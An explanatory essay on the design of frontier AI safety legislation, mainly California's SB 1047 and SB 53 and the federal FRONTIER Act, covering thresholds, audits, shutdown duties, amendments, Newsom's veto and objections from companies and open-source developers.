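# How comprehensive frontier AI safety bills are designed, opposed and split into separate laws

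## What a frontier AI safety bill contains

A frontier AI safety bill aims to prevent rare but very large harms by putting duties on the companies that train the most powerful general-purpose AI models. California's SB 1047 (2024), which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, was the first major American bill of this kind. Legislatures in California, New York and Illinois have since passed narrower bills, and members of Congress have drafted several federal versions.

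Drafters borrow heavily from one another. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared six state bills with three European, international and company frameworks and found four duties in all nine. A developer must write a safety framework (a plan for managing catastrophic risk), assess the risks of its models, take measures to reduce those risks, and publish the framework, often with redactions. There is less agreement on other duties. Legislators added outside audits to several bills and later removed them.

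Frontier AI safety bills target catastrophic risk, which has a fairly settled definition. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover biased hiring software or job losses, and a drop in a company's share price does not count as damage.

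### Which models and which companies

SB 53 defines a foundation model as an AI model with broad training data, general outputs and many possible uses. A frontier model is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 operations (elementary steps of arithmetic). Operations used in later fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model) count toward the total.

Legislators use computing power as a proxy for dangerous capability. Nobody can measure the capabilities of a model that does not exist yet, but a company can work out its computing budget in advance, so it can tell whether a law applies before it commits to an expensive training run. SB 53 comes close to stating this reasoning. When California's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions each year, it must consider whether developers can determine their status early, how simple the determination is, and whether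 outsiders can verify it. According to CSIS, the threshold number comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

Outsiders have difficulty verifying whether a model exceeds the threshold, because they often have to estimate how much computing a company used. Epoch AI, a research group that makes such estimates, listed only three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026, and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The true number above 10^26 was probably higher, since the list excludes models whose computing use nobody can estimate. A fixed threshold also becomes less useful as training methods improve, because developers can reach the same capability with less computing, and a dangerous model may then fall below the threshold.

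Most bills also include a test of developer size, because a computing threshold alone would treat a university consortium like a trillion-dollar company. Under SB 53, every frontier developer must report incidents and publish a basic transparency report. Developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year count as large frontier developers and must also write and follow a safety framework. Revenue is easy to check, but a revenue test misses a laboratory that spends billions before it sells anything.

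Spending tests are meant to address that gap. Michigan's H.B. 4668 would cover developers that spent more than $5 million on computing for one model and more than $100 million across their models in twelve months. CSIS thinks these thresholds may be meant to cover cheap but capable models such as China's DeepSeek-R1. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) places a company in its upper tiers only if it meets both a revenue test and an AI spending test, so a company with no revenue stays out of those tiers however much it spends.

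### The usual parts and what each one needs

| Part | What it is for | What it needs in order to work |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Fix which models, companies and dangers the law covers | Nothing else, but every other part relies on them |
| Safety framework | Makes a developer plan for catastrophic risk and commit to the plan | Definitions of the risk and of the developer |
| Transparency report | Tells the public what a new model is for and how its risk assessments came out | A safety framework, for the part about risk |
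| Incident reporting | Gets news of serious failures to government quickly | An agency to receive and review the reports |
| Audit | Gives an outsider's check on the developer | A published framework, or an independent standard of safety |
| Whistleblower protection | Lets staff disclose dangers without losing their jobs | A definition of what staff may report, and to whom |
| Liability and penalties | Give developers a financial reason to take care | A duty or a harm to sue over, and someone entitled to sue |
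| Power to stop a model | Halts a model that presents an extreme danger | Evidence of the danger, and someone who still controls the model |
| Rulemaking | Lets an agency fill in technical detail and update it | An agency with the authority and expertise |
| Preemption | Replaces differing state rules with one federal rule | Federal duties, unless the state rules are simply to vanish |

Definitions are the least conspicuous part of a bill, but small edits to them can greatly change what it requires. California's SB 53 counts the theft of model weights (the numerical parameters a model acquires in training) as a critical safety incident only if death or bodily injury results, while the federal FRONTIER Act counts the theft whether or not anyone is hurt. If a foreign intelligence service stole a company's weights and nobody was hurt, the company would have to report the theft under the federal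 bill but not under the California law.

Many of the other provisions depend on the safety framework. Under SB 53, a large developer's transparency reports must summarize the assessments it carried out under its framework, the ban on misleading statements covers its claims about following the framework, and penalties apply to any failure to follow it. Without the framework, a transparency report would contain only items such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses.

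Audits come in two kinds. A compliance audit checks whether a developer did what it promised in its own safety framework. An adequacy assessment judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. If a developer promises two days of testing for dangerous biological knowledge, it passes a compliance audit by testing for two days. Only an adequacy assessment would address whether two days is enough.

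The FRONTIER Act provides for checks of both compliance and adequacy. Its compliance auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with its framework, describes material deviations and examines internal controls. Independent verification organizations, private bodies that the government licenses, assess adequacy. They judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is hard to apply because there is no settled method for weighing, say, faster drug discovery against a small probability of mass death.

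A compliance audit therefore needs fairly little besides a published framework and access to records, while an adequacy assessment tends to involve a government office that sets standards and polices conflicts of interest. Legislators can require audits without creating that office. Illinois's SB 315, for example, requires independent audits but creates no licensing system for the auditors, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Rulemaking can also make a compliance audit more like an adequacy assessment. The FRONTIER Act gives a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to issue minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Once those requirements exist, a developer can no longer pass a compliance audit with a framework that promises almost nothing.

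Incident reporting is less demanding, but it requires an agency to receive the reports. California chose its Office of Emergency Services, which must set up a reporting channel, review what developers send, and publish an anonymized summary each year from 2027. A legislature could require incident reporting without also requiring a framework or an audit. The reports' usefulness would then depend on whether the agency employs people who can interpret them.

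Whistleblower protection depends least on the rest of the bill. SB 53 puts it in the Labor Code, separate from the transparency chapter that sets out developers' other duties, and gives it its own definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. An employee responsible for managing such risks may report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the transparency chapter. If the transparency chapter were removed, employees could still report dangers. The Labor Code chapter does take its definitions of "foundation model" and "frontier developer" from the transparency chapter, so a legislator who wanted to pass it separately would have to add a few lines to define them.

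Penalties need a separate duty to enforce, but a legislature could create liability without requiring any framework or report, by letting people injured by a model sue its developer. SB 53 enforces its transparency duties through civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General may seek. These penalties apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers also have duties to publish and report, but that chapter sets no fine for breaching them.

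Bills have placed the power to stop a model with either developers or the government. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their own models. CSIS found no such requirement in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Some of the evidence would come from the licensed assessors, who must refer an imminent danger to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could act without the assessors, but would have less evidence.

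Preemption limits state law and places no duty on developers. Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides state law that conflicts with it, and Congress may also bar states from regulating a subject. Drafters can limit the bar by time, activity or topic. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Great American AI Act, a federal draft of June 2026, would have blocked for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Preemption in the FRONTIER Act has no expiry date but is limited to a list of topics: transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, each as it relates to catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes the aim as matching preemption to the functions that the federal law takes over. Whistleblower protection is not on the list, so California's whistleblower chapter would probably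 survive. If Congress removed audits from such a bill but left auditing on the preemption list, states would lose the power to require audits and no federal audit would replace them.

### Legislative rules that bear on splitting

Many state constitutions limit each bill to one subject, but this rule mostly does not force legislators to split large AI bills. California's clause, reproduced in Justia's *California Constitution*, requires that a statute "embrace but one subject, which shall be expressed in its title". In *Harbor v. Deukmejian*, Mosk (1987) wrote for a unanimous state supreme court that the rule's main purpose is to prevent log-rolling, where legislators combine proposals that could not each win a majority and pass them with pooled votes. A bill satisfies the rule if its provisions are functionally related, or reasonably germane to one another or to the bill's object.

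The bill in that case clearly violated the single-subject rule. It changed about 150 sections of law under the title "fiscal affairs", covering subjects from contractors' licensing to the length of concession contracts in state parks. Safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protection are much more closely related, because they apply to the same companies and address the same risks. SB 53 spans three legal codes, and the provision least related to the rest is CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster.

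Illinois courts are similarly lenient. In *Wirtz v. Quinn* (Burke, 2011), the court asked whether each provision had a "natural and logical connection" to the subject. It upheld an act that combined video gambling, lottery management, liquor taxes and vehicle fees, because all of it helped to pay for capital projects. But the opinion also cites an earlier case in which the court struck down a bill that had grown from 8 pages to 200 and that the state defended as a bill about "public safety". An AI safety bill would do better to name frontier AI as its subject than to rely on a label that broad.

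New York's constitution limits only private and local bills to one subject, so the limit doesn't apply to a statewide AI law (New York State Senate, *Private or local bills to embrace only one subject*).

The veto matters more. Mosk also held that a California governor may reduce or strike items of appropriation but must otherwise approve or reject a bill whole. A governor who objects to one duty in a comprehensive bill can therefore block it only by vetoing the whole bill. Separate bills let the governor choose among them, but legislators who fear that choice can make one bill take effect only if another becomes law, as they did with the Illinois act in *Wirtz*. Linking bills this way is risky. The appellate court in *Wirtz* found the act unconstitutional and held that three others were therefore invalid too, though the state supreme court reversed.

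Congress has no equivalent rule. The National Law Review notes that the US Constitution does not contain one, and a July 2025 bill, the *One Subject at a Time Act*, would create one by statute. House members filed a "single subject" statement with each bill in 2024, as the Congressional Record's *Constitutional Authority and Single Subject Statements* shows, but these statements do not give courts a ground to strike a law down. Members can therefore attach AI provisions to almost any bill. In 2025 they put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget package, and the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it.

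When a House bill touches several committees' territory, the Speaker names a primary committee and may send the bill to others, either at introduction or after another committee has reported it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the House*. The Speaker may also divide a bill and refer the parts separately. The FRONTIER Act went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology on 23 July 2026, the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Each subject added to a bill may bring in another committee where the bill can stall.

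Sponsors often circulate a large package for comment as a discussion draft before they introduce a bill. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026) was such a draft, with transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection in a single subtitle. The FRONTIER Act came out of that broader framework, according to Rep. Obernolte's office (2026). Splitting a package is easy at this stage because sponsors can drop or separate parts without a recorded vote.

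A severability clause keeps the rest of a law in force if a court strikes down one part. SB 53 has a clause that preserves any provisions that can take effect without the invalid one. The FRONTIER Act has no such clause, but courts can sever an invalid provision without one. In either case, the provisions still depend on each other as the table shows. For example, if a court struck out the duty to publish a safety framework but left the compliance audit in force, the auditor would have nothing to check.

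### Open-weight models

Most of these duties are written as if the developer keeps the model on its own computers and sells access to it. Such a developer can monitor how people use the model, change it, cut off a customer or shut the model down. An open-weight developer publishes the weights, so anyone can download the model, run it privately and retrain it. People often call such models open source, though the developer may not release the training data or code.

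Duties that a developer can carry out before release are fairly easy to apply to open-weight models. These include writing a framework, testing the model, publishing the results and protecting staff from retaliation. Under the FRONTIER Act, releasing weights is an example of a "substantial modification", a change significant enough to require a risk assessment.

The duties that apply after release are the difficult ones. A developer may never learn of an incident on a stranger's computer, and it cannot install a new safeguard in copies it does not hold. Fine-tuning can also remove the original safeguards. The law does not easily pass the duties on to whoever did the fine-tuning, because SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of computing themselves, and a person who downloads a frontier model and adds a little training uses far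 less.

Stopping a model is harder still. The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act extend to modified versions of a model, including versions fine-tuned or merged with another model. But the orders bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act in concert with them. Someone who downloaded the weights months earlier and works alone appears to be outside that group, and even an order naming that person could not recall the other copies.

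## California's SB 1047: every duty in one bill

SB 1047 combined most of the parts in the table above. State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote it, and three advocacy groups co-sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), put duties on AI developers, their auditors and companies that rent out large amounts of computing power. It also gave new work to a state agency and the Attorney General.

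### Which models and which harms

The bill applied to "covered models". Until 2027, a newly trained model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A fine-tuned version of a covered model counted as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency could change both computing thresholds, but the dollar amounts would change only with inflation. The agency therefore could not extend the bill to a cheaply trained model, however dangerous.

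Unlike SB 53, the bill had no revenue test, so a laboratory with no sales could have owed the full set of duties.

The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", which it defined as any of the following:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that results in mass casualties
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it
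- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity

The bill did not define "mass casualties", and the last item left courts considerable room for interpretation. But the bill excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harms that the developer's model did not cause or materially enable.

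### What a developer had to do

Before training a model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers, and write a safety and security protocol, the bill's name for a safety framework. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test the model, how the tests allowed for later modifications, and when the developer would shut the model down. It also had to be specific enough for an outsider to check compliance. The developer had to publish the protocol, with redactions only for public safety, trade secrets and legally confidential information, and the Attorney General could demand the full version.

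The protections in a developer's protocol had to be good enough to meet its separate duty of reasonable care, so publishing a weak protocol and following it would not satisfy the bill. That duty required the care a reasonable person in the developer's position would take to avoid producing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Before training began, the developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training run and every copy of the model, modified or not, that the developer controlled. Before a shutdown, the developer had to consider whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure. The duty did not cover copies that other people controlled. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) assured open-source users that the models they downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

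The developer had further duties before releasing the model or using it for anything except training, evaluation or legal compliance. These duties would also have applied to a company that kept a model private but used it to write in-house software. The developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and record its tests in enough detail for others to replicate them. It also had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to ensure that the model's actions could be traced back to it.

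If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not use or release the model. This was the bill's strictest provision. The developer judged the risk itself rather than applying for a licence, and the Attorney General could challenge that judgement in court.

A senior officer had to sign a statement of compliance for the Attorney General within 30 days of a model's first use or release, and every year afterwards. The statement had to include an assessment of the risk that the protocol would be insufficient even if the company followed it. This was the bill's nearest equivalent to a public transparency report for each new model, which it did not require.

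The bill also required the developer, from January 2026, to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted audit report. The auditor would check compliance with all the developer duties above, including the duties of reasonable care. An auditor could hardly judge reasonable care without assessing whether the safeguards were adequate, so the audit would go beyond checking whether the developer had kept its own promises.

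Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the Attorney General. An incident was an event that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm through, for example, theft of the weights, a critical failure of controls, or a model acting without a user's request. Unlike SB 53's rule on stolen weights, this definition did not require anyone to have been hurt.

The whistleblower provisions let employees tell the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner about violations of the developer duties, or about an unreasonable risk of critical harm from any AI model, including one too small to be covered by the rest of the bill. "Employees" included contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks, as well as corporate officers. Developers also had to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send anyone who made a report monthly updates on the investigation.

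### Computing companies, the state and enforcement

The bill required operators of large computing clusters to check any customer who used enough computing power to train a covered model. Operators had to record the customer's identity, business purpose and means of payment, assess whether the customer intended to train such a model, and be able to shut down the customer's resources. The bill defined a cluster partly by a theoretical maximum capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. At that rate, a cluster would take about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations.

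CalCompute was a planned public computing cluster meant to give researchers and smaller companies access to computing power. The bill provided only for a 14-member consortium to design the cluster, and only if the legislature funded that work in a later budget.

The bill would have required the Government Operations Agency to do three things by 2027 and every year afterwards: update the computing thresholds, issue binding rules for audits, and issue guidance on preventing critical harm. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have overseen the agency's work and would have had to approve the thresholds, rules and guidance before they took effect. Its members would have included experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety, and one member each from industry and the open-source community.

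The bill would have let the Attorney General enforce it through civil lawsuits. The largest penalties were up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30 percent for later ones. They applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. A developer whose only violation was failing to publish its protocol would not normally have faced such a penalty, though a court could have ordered it to publish. The Attorney General could also have sought damages, including punitive damages.

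A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would consider four factors, none of them conclusive: the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

### A worked example

Suppose a company called Alder spends $150 million on computing to train a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations. The model meets both tests, so Alder has every developer duty and faces penalties of up to $15 million for a first violation and $45 million for a later one. A second company, Birch, then fine-tunes the model. At Alder's prices, $1 million buys 10^24 operations.

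| Birch's spending | Operations | Status of Birch's version | Birch's duties as a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 5 × 10^24 | Apparently neither a covered model nor a derivative | None |
| $15 million | 1.5 × 10^25 | A derivative of Alder's model | None |
| $40 million | 4 × 10^25 | A new covered model | All of them |

In the $15 million case, Alder must also take reasonable care over safeguards for Birch's version, because the bill applied that duty to "covered model derivatives" as well as to the original. But if Birch runs its version on its own machines, Alder does not have to report incidents involving it or be able to shut it down.

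Birch's $5 million version seems not to have counted as a derivative, because the definition included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. This was probably a drafting mistake, since even an unmodified copy counted. It may not have helped Alder much. Alder's testing procedure still had to assess the risks of modification by any means, including fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards, and Alder could still be responsible if its original model materially enabled a harm.

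At these prices, the $10 million cost threshold does not affect whether Birch is a developer, because 3 × 10^25 operations cost $30 million. But if prices fell to a fifth, the same fine-tuning would cost $6 million, and Birch would have owed no developer duties under the final version of the bill. It would have owed all of them under the June version, which had no cost test for fine-tuning. The cost threshold would also have protected small firms if the agency had lowered the computing threshold for fine-tuning after 2027.

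### The amendments of 2024

Legislators amended SB 1047 several times, and the most important changes came in August. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, gives the co-sponsors' reasons for them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* and mostly credits unnamed companies, academics and open-source developers. The AI company Anthropic's requests are easier to trace because it set them out in a letter of 23 July to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee (Anthropic, 2024). Each of the four main changes addresses a point in that letter, though others may have asked for the same changes.

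The first change removed the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state office that would have reviewed developers' certifications, accredited auditors and charged fees. Anthropic argued that the office would have a broad, vague mandate and no firsthand experience of building frontier models. Calvin cites worries about "excessive institutional overhead". But legislators moved the Division's main powers to the Government Operations Agency. Anthropic had wanted the agency's only power to be raising the threshold for covered models, but it also gained the power to write binding rules for auditors, where the Division would have issued guidance.

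Legislators also narrowed the penalties for violations that had not yet harmed anyone. Anthropic had argued that the state should mainly punish companies that caused catastrophes, because nobody yet knew which safety practices worked. The final text kept penalties for imminent threats and let the Attorney General seek court orders before any harm, so Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* overstated the change when it reported that the Attorney General could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. Anthropic would have let the state act against a company that failed to publish its protocol or lied about it. The amendment went further than Anthropic had asked, because the final bill's main penalties applied to such failures only if they led to harm or an imminent threat.

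The third change removed the penalty of perjury. Earlier versions of the bill, as summarized in CalMatters' *SB 1047*, required developers to certify compliance under that penalty. Anthropic asked to remove criminal penalties and terms such as "perjury", and the certificate became an ordinary statement to the Attorney General. According to Calvin, an executive still could not have lied freely, because existing law on submitting false documents to a public agency applied.

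Finally, the standard of care changed from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". In the June version, a developer's protocol had to provide reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Anthropic cited this as an example of a standard that the state should not enforce before harm occurred, and proposed that courts consider the quality of a company's protocol when deciding whether it had used reasonable care. The two standards differ most when thorough, well-designed tests fail to reveal a dangerous ability, because the developer might have failed to provide reasonable assurance but still have taken reasonable care. The new standard was also more familiar to courts, because it is the usual one in negligence cases.

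Anthropic got several smaller changes too. Legislators removed a rule requiring cloud companies and developers to publish uniform prices, and added a $10 million threshold for fine-tuning. Anthropic had proposed $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever was greater, which would have set the threshold at $15 million for Alder's model. But legislators kept the customer checks for computing clusters and the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, which Anthropic wanted to extend to 15 days.

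Some amendments made the bill stricter. Legislators moved the start of yearly audits from 2028 to 2026 and required developers to publish their protocols and audit reports, which under earlier versions went only to the Division. In a letter to the Governor on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as about halfway between the original and its own proposal. It thought the benefits now "likely outweigh" the costs, but was not certain. It still worried about the Attorney General's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred, and about auditors having to assess "reasonable care".

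### The votes and the veto

The Senate first passed the bill in May by 32 votes to 1. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024) records that the Assembly passed it by 48 to 16 on 28 August. The Senate approved the amended version the next day by 29 to 9, according to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. By then Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, as Axios reported in *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

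Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September and gave three main reasons in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024). The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous, so it could give the public "a false sense of security". Its rules did not depend on whether a company used a model in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. And it was not based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

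The first reason is partly persuasive. The bill would not have covered a small model built to design proteins, even though such a model might help someone make a biological weapon. The Government Operations Agency could not have fixed this, because it had no power to change the $100 million minimum. But covering small models would have extended the bill to many more companies, which fits poorly with Newsom's concern about curtailing innovation.

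Newsom's second reason is weaker. He objected that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" whenever a large system performed them. But a general-purpose model that drafts emails for one customer may be able to help another plan a cyberattack, and its developer often cannot know in advance how customers will use it. Regulating AI according to where it is used makes more sense for harms such as biased hiring, which come mainly from how an organization uses the system. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, replied that the bill mostly required companies to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. That understates the bill's requirements, which also included taking reasonable care and withholding some releases.

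Almost everything in Newsom's veto message concerns which models to cover, and the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) read it the same way. Newsom did not object to the audits, the shutdown duty, the whistleblower protections or the liability, and did not complain that the bill combined too many duties. He mentioned the Board of Frontier Models only when he described the bill. He agreed that developers must adopt safety protocols and that bad actors should face severe, enforceable consequences. Senator Scott Wiener complained in his office's response, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, that the message faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and that the Governor's office had not raised these points while the bill could still be amended.

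Taken at face value, Newsom's veto message implies that splitting the bill would not have helped, because a separate audit or transparency bill for the same models would have been open to the same objections. But his later conduct suggests that the duties mattered more than he said. A year later he signed SB 53, which also selects models by computing power, regardless of the setting in which companies use them, but drops the audits, the shutdown duty and the bar on release. Another possible explanation is that SB 53 met his demand for a firmer empirical basis, since it drew on recommendations from an expert group he convened after the veto. Still, if he had mainly objected to which models SB 1047 covered, he should have objected to SB 53 too.

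## What companies and open-source developers objected to in SB 1047

Opponents of SB 1047 said much more about its individual duties than Governor Newsom did in his veto message. Legislators amended the bill heavily in mid-August 2024, so an objection that was fair in July could be out of date by the time the bill reached the Governor. Andreessen Horowitz, Mozilla and Fei-Fei Li wrote their letters before the amendments, and OpenAI and the California Chamber of Commerce wrote theirs afterward.

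### Liability and the standard of care

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that the bill created new civil liability. It pointed out that a contract usually governs the use of software and can bar negligence claims for purely economic loss. It also complained that the bill barely defined "reasonable assurance", the standard that safety protocols then had to meet. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), which build or host open-source software and models, also wanted a clearer definition. They compared AI models to word processors, whose developers cannot promise that nobody will use the software to write a ransom note.

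In an open letter of 1 July, Wiener (2024) had replied that people harmed by a model could already sue its developer under ordinary tort law. He argued that the bill was narrower because only the Attorney General could sue, and only after a catastrophe. He was wrong about the second condition, since the June text also provided remedies for an imminent risk to public safety, according to a summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. But Andreessen Horowitz's point about contracts is also weak, because most victims of a chemical weapon or an attack on a power grid would have no contract with the developer.

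Anthropic, which did not support the bill at the time, gave the best answer to the word-processor comparison. It argued that a laptop manufacturer has no realistic way to stop a terrorist from using the laptop to plan an attack. An AI developer can train its model to refuse, so it should have to investigate catastrophic uses and take reasonable measures against them. This reasoning is weaker for open-weight models, because users can train the refusals away.

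The August change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" resolved most of the complaint about vagueness, but the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) still objected. In its *Floor Alert* (2024), CalChamber compared developers to engine makers who had to guarantee that nobody would ever build a dangerous car, and asked whether a release could ever be reasonable if some possibility of harm remained. Neither point fits the final text, which prohibited unreasonable risks and did not require guarantees. CalChamber had a stronger complaint that "critical harms" could include automated phishing, though only a campaign that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage would have qualified.

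The startup incubator Y Combinator circulated a letter, signed by more than 130 founders, warning that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). This was false because, as Wiener replied, perjury requires a knowingly false statement. Andreessen Horowitz argued more carefully that officers would have to swear to rough estimates of risk, and that their lawyers would advise them to list every conceivable danger, making the certificates long and uninformative. That seems plausible, but both arguments no longer applied once legislators removed the penalty of perjury.

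### Enforcement before any harm

Anthropic objected to penalizing companies before any harm had occurred, citing its own experience. Its leaders had spent months writing the Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary safety framework, yet the first product launch under the policy still exposed many ambiguities. Anthropic called such policies "wet clay" and warned that the state might lock the industry into practices that did not work. It preferred to deter companies by holding them liable if their defective protocols contributed to a catastrophe.

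Deterrence is limited when the harm is very large, because the damages from a mass-casualty event could exceed everything a developer owns. A company under pressure from competitors may also discount a small chance of disaster. Wiener told legislators that nobody knew who would run these companies in five years or what profit pressures they would face. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The Markup that companies should not be trusted to follow their own procedures. He alleged that in 2022 Microsoft had given an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without the required approval. In an op-ed quoted in Andrews's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who supported the bill along with Geoffrey Hinton, objected to letting corporations "grade their own homework".

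By August, Anthropic agreed with part of this. It wrote to Newsom that if the law required only transparency, companies could declare very weak safety practices and face nothing worse than public disapproval.

Other opponents doubted that there was any danger. The trade association NetChoice (2024) called the harms "theoretical" and cited research concluding that language models cannot learn independently or acquire new skills. But a model doesn't need to learn independently to help someone make a weapon. Lofgren (2024), a California congresswoman and the senior Democrat on the House science committee, said the bill neglected demonstrated problems such as discrimination and misinformation. Senator Wiener (2024) answered that OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves identified weapons capabilities as a potential threat from their models. He also quoted Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who expected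 advanced models to be able to create novel pathogens soon.

The amendments only partly addressed the objection to early enforcement, because the Attorney General could still seek court orders before any harm occurred. Anthropic thought the remaining burdens would be manageable if the state used its powers judiciously. When it endorsed SB 53 a year later, Anthropic criticized the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the earlier effort. That criticism is hard to reconcile with its earlier August letter, which praised SB 1047 for leaving the details of safety protocols to companies.

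### The shutdown duty and downloaded models

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, warned in Fortune (2024) that SB 1047 would stifle open-source development and academic research. Much of Li's argument concerned what opponents called the "kill switch". In a passage that CalChamber (2024) quoted, Li wrote that programmers would hesitate to build on a model if they feared that programs they had downloaded would be deleted. Lofgren likewise argued that entrepreneurs would not build products around a system that its developer could turn off.

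Wiener replied that the shutdown duty never applied to copies outside the developer's control, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Li the same. Andreessen Horowitz disputed this by citing the bill's text, which partly supported its reading. The June definition of "full shutdown" included "a covered model" without qualification, and limited only derivatives to those the developer controlled. But the same text counted an unmodified copy as a derivative, so downloaded copies were probably already exempt. The final wording removed the doubt by specifying a covered model "controlled by a developer", as quoted in thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047*.

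Li's fear of deletion therefore had no basis in the final bill. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) listed the kill switch among the provisions opponents had misrepresented. Lofgren's worry does apply to products that depend on a model running on its developer's computers, because a court could have ordered the developer to shut the model down. But the developer can already withdraw the model whenever it likes.

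Andreessen Horowitz also argued that developers cannot know before training whether the bill will cover a model, so every developer would have to build in a kill switch. That is mistaken, because a developer can work out in advance how much computing power training will use and what it will cost. The firm's argument that hackers could also exploit a kill switch was better.

### Responsibility for other people's fine-tuned versions

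The open-source objection with the most support in the final text was that companies have little or no control over a model once someone else has downloaded it. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reports that the AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta and IBM, raised this objection. Meta complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" in a letter quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. CalChamber gave the example of a third party fine-tuning a model on weapons data that the original developer had left out. Lofgren expected developers to stop releasing open models in response.

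Gandhi, writing for Encode Justice in *Setting the Record Straight*, replied that the $10 million threshold protected developers whose models others had heavily fine-tuned. But the threshold does not help in the case CalChamber raised, because adding a modest amount of dangerous data or removing a model's safeguards costs far less than $10 million. The original developer would have kept its duties toward those versions.

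CalChamber overstated the bill when it said that developers would be "automatically liable", because the final text made liability depend on reasonable care. But the bill left unclear how much care is reasonable when anyone can retrain the model. If a developer's tests showed that a few thousand dollars of fine-tuning would turn its model into a competent assistant for making pathogens, the developer probably could not have published the weights.

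According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Wiener argued that the bill encouraged developers to reduce risks early without unduly burdening the open ecosystem. That seems right for most models, but the bill would have banned the open release of the model in this example, and its supporters should be willing to defend that outcome.

### The wider case for open models

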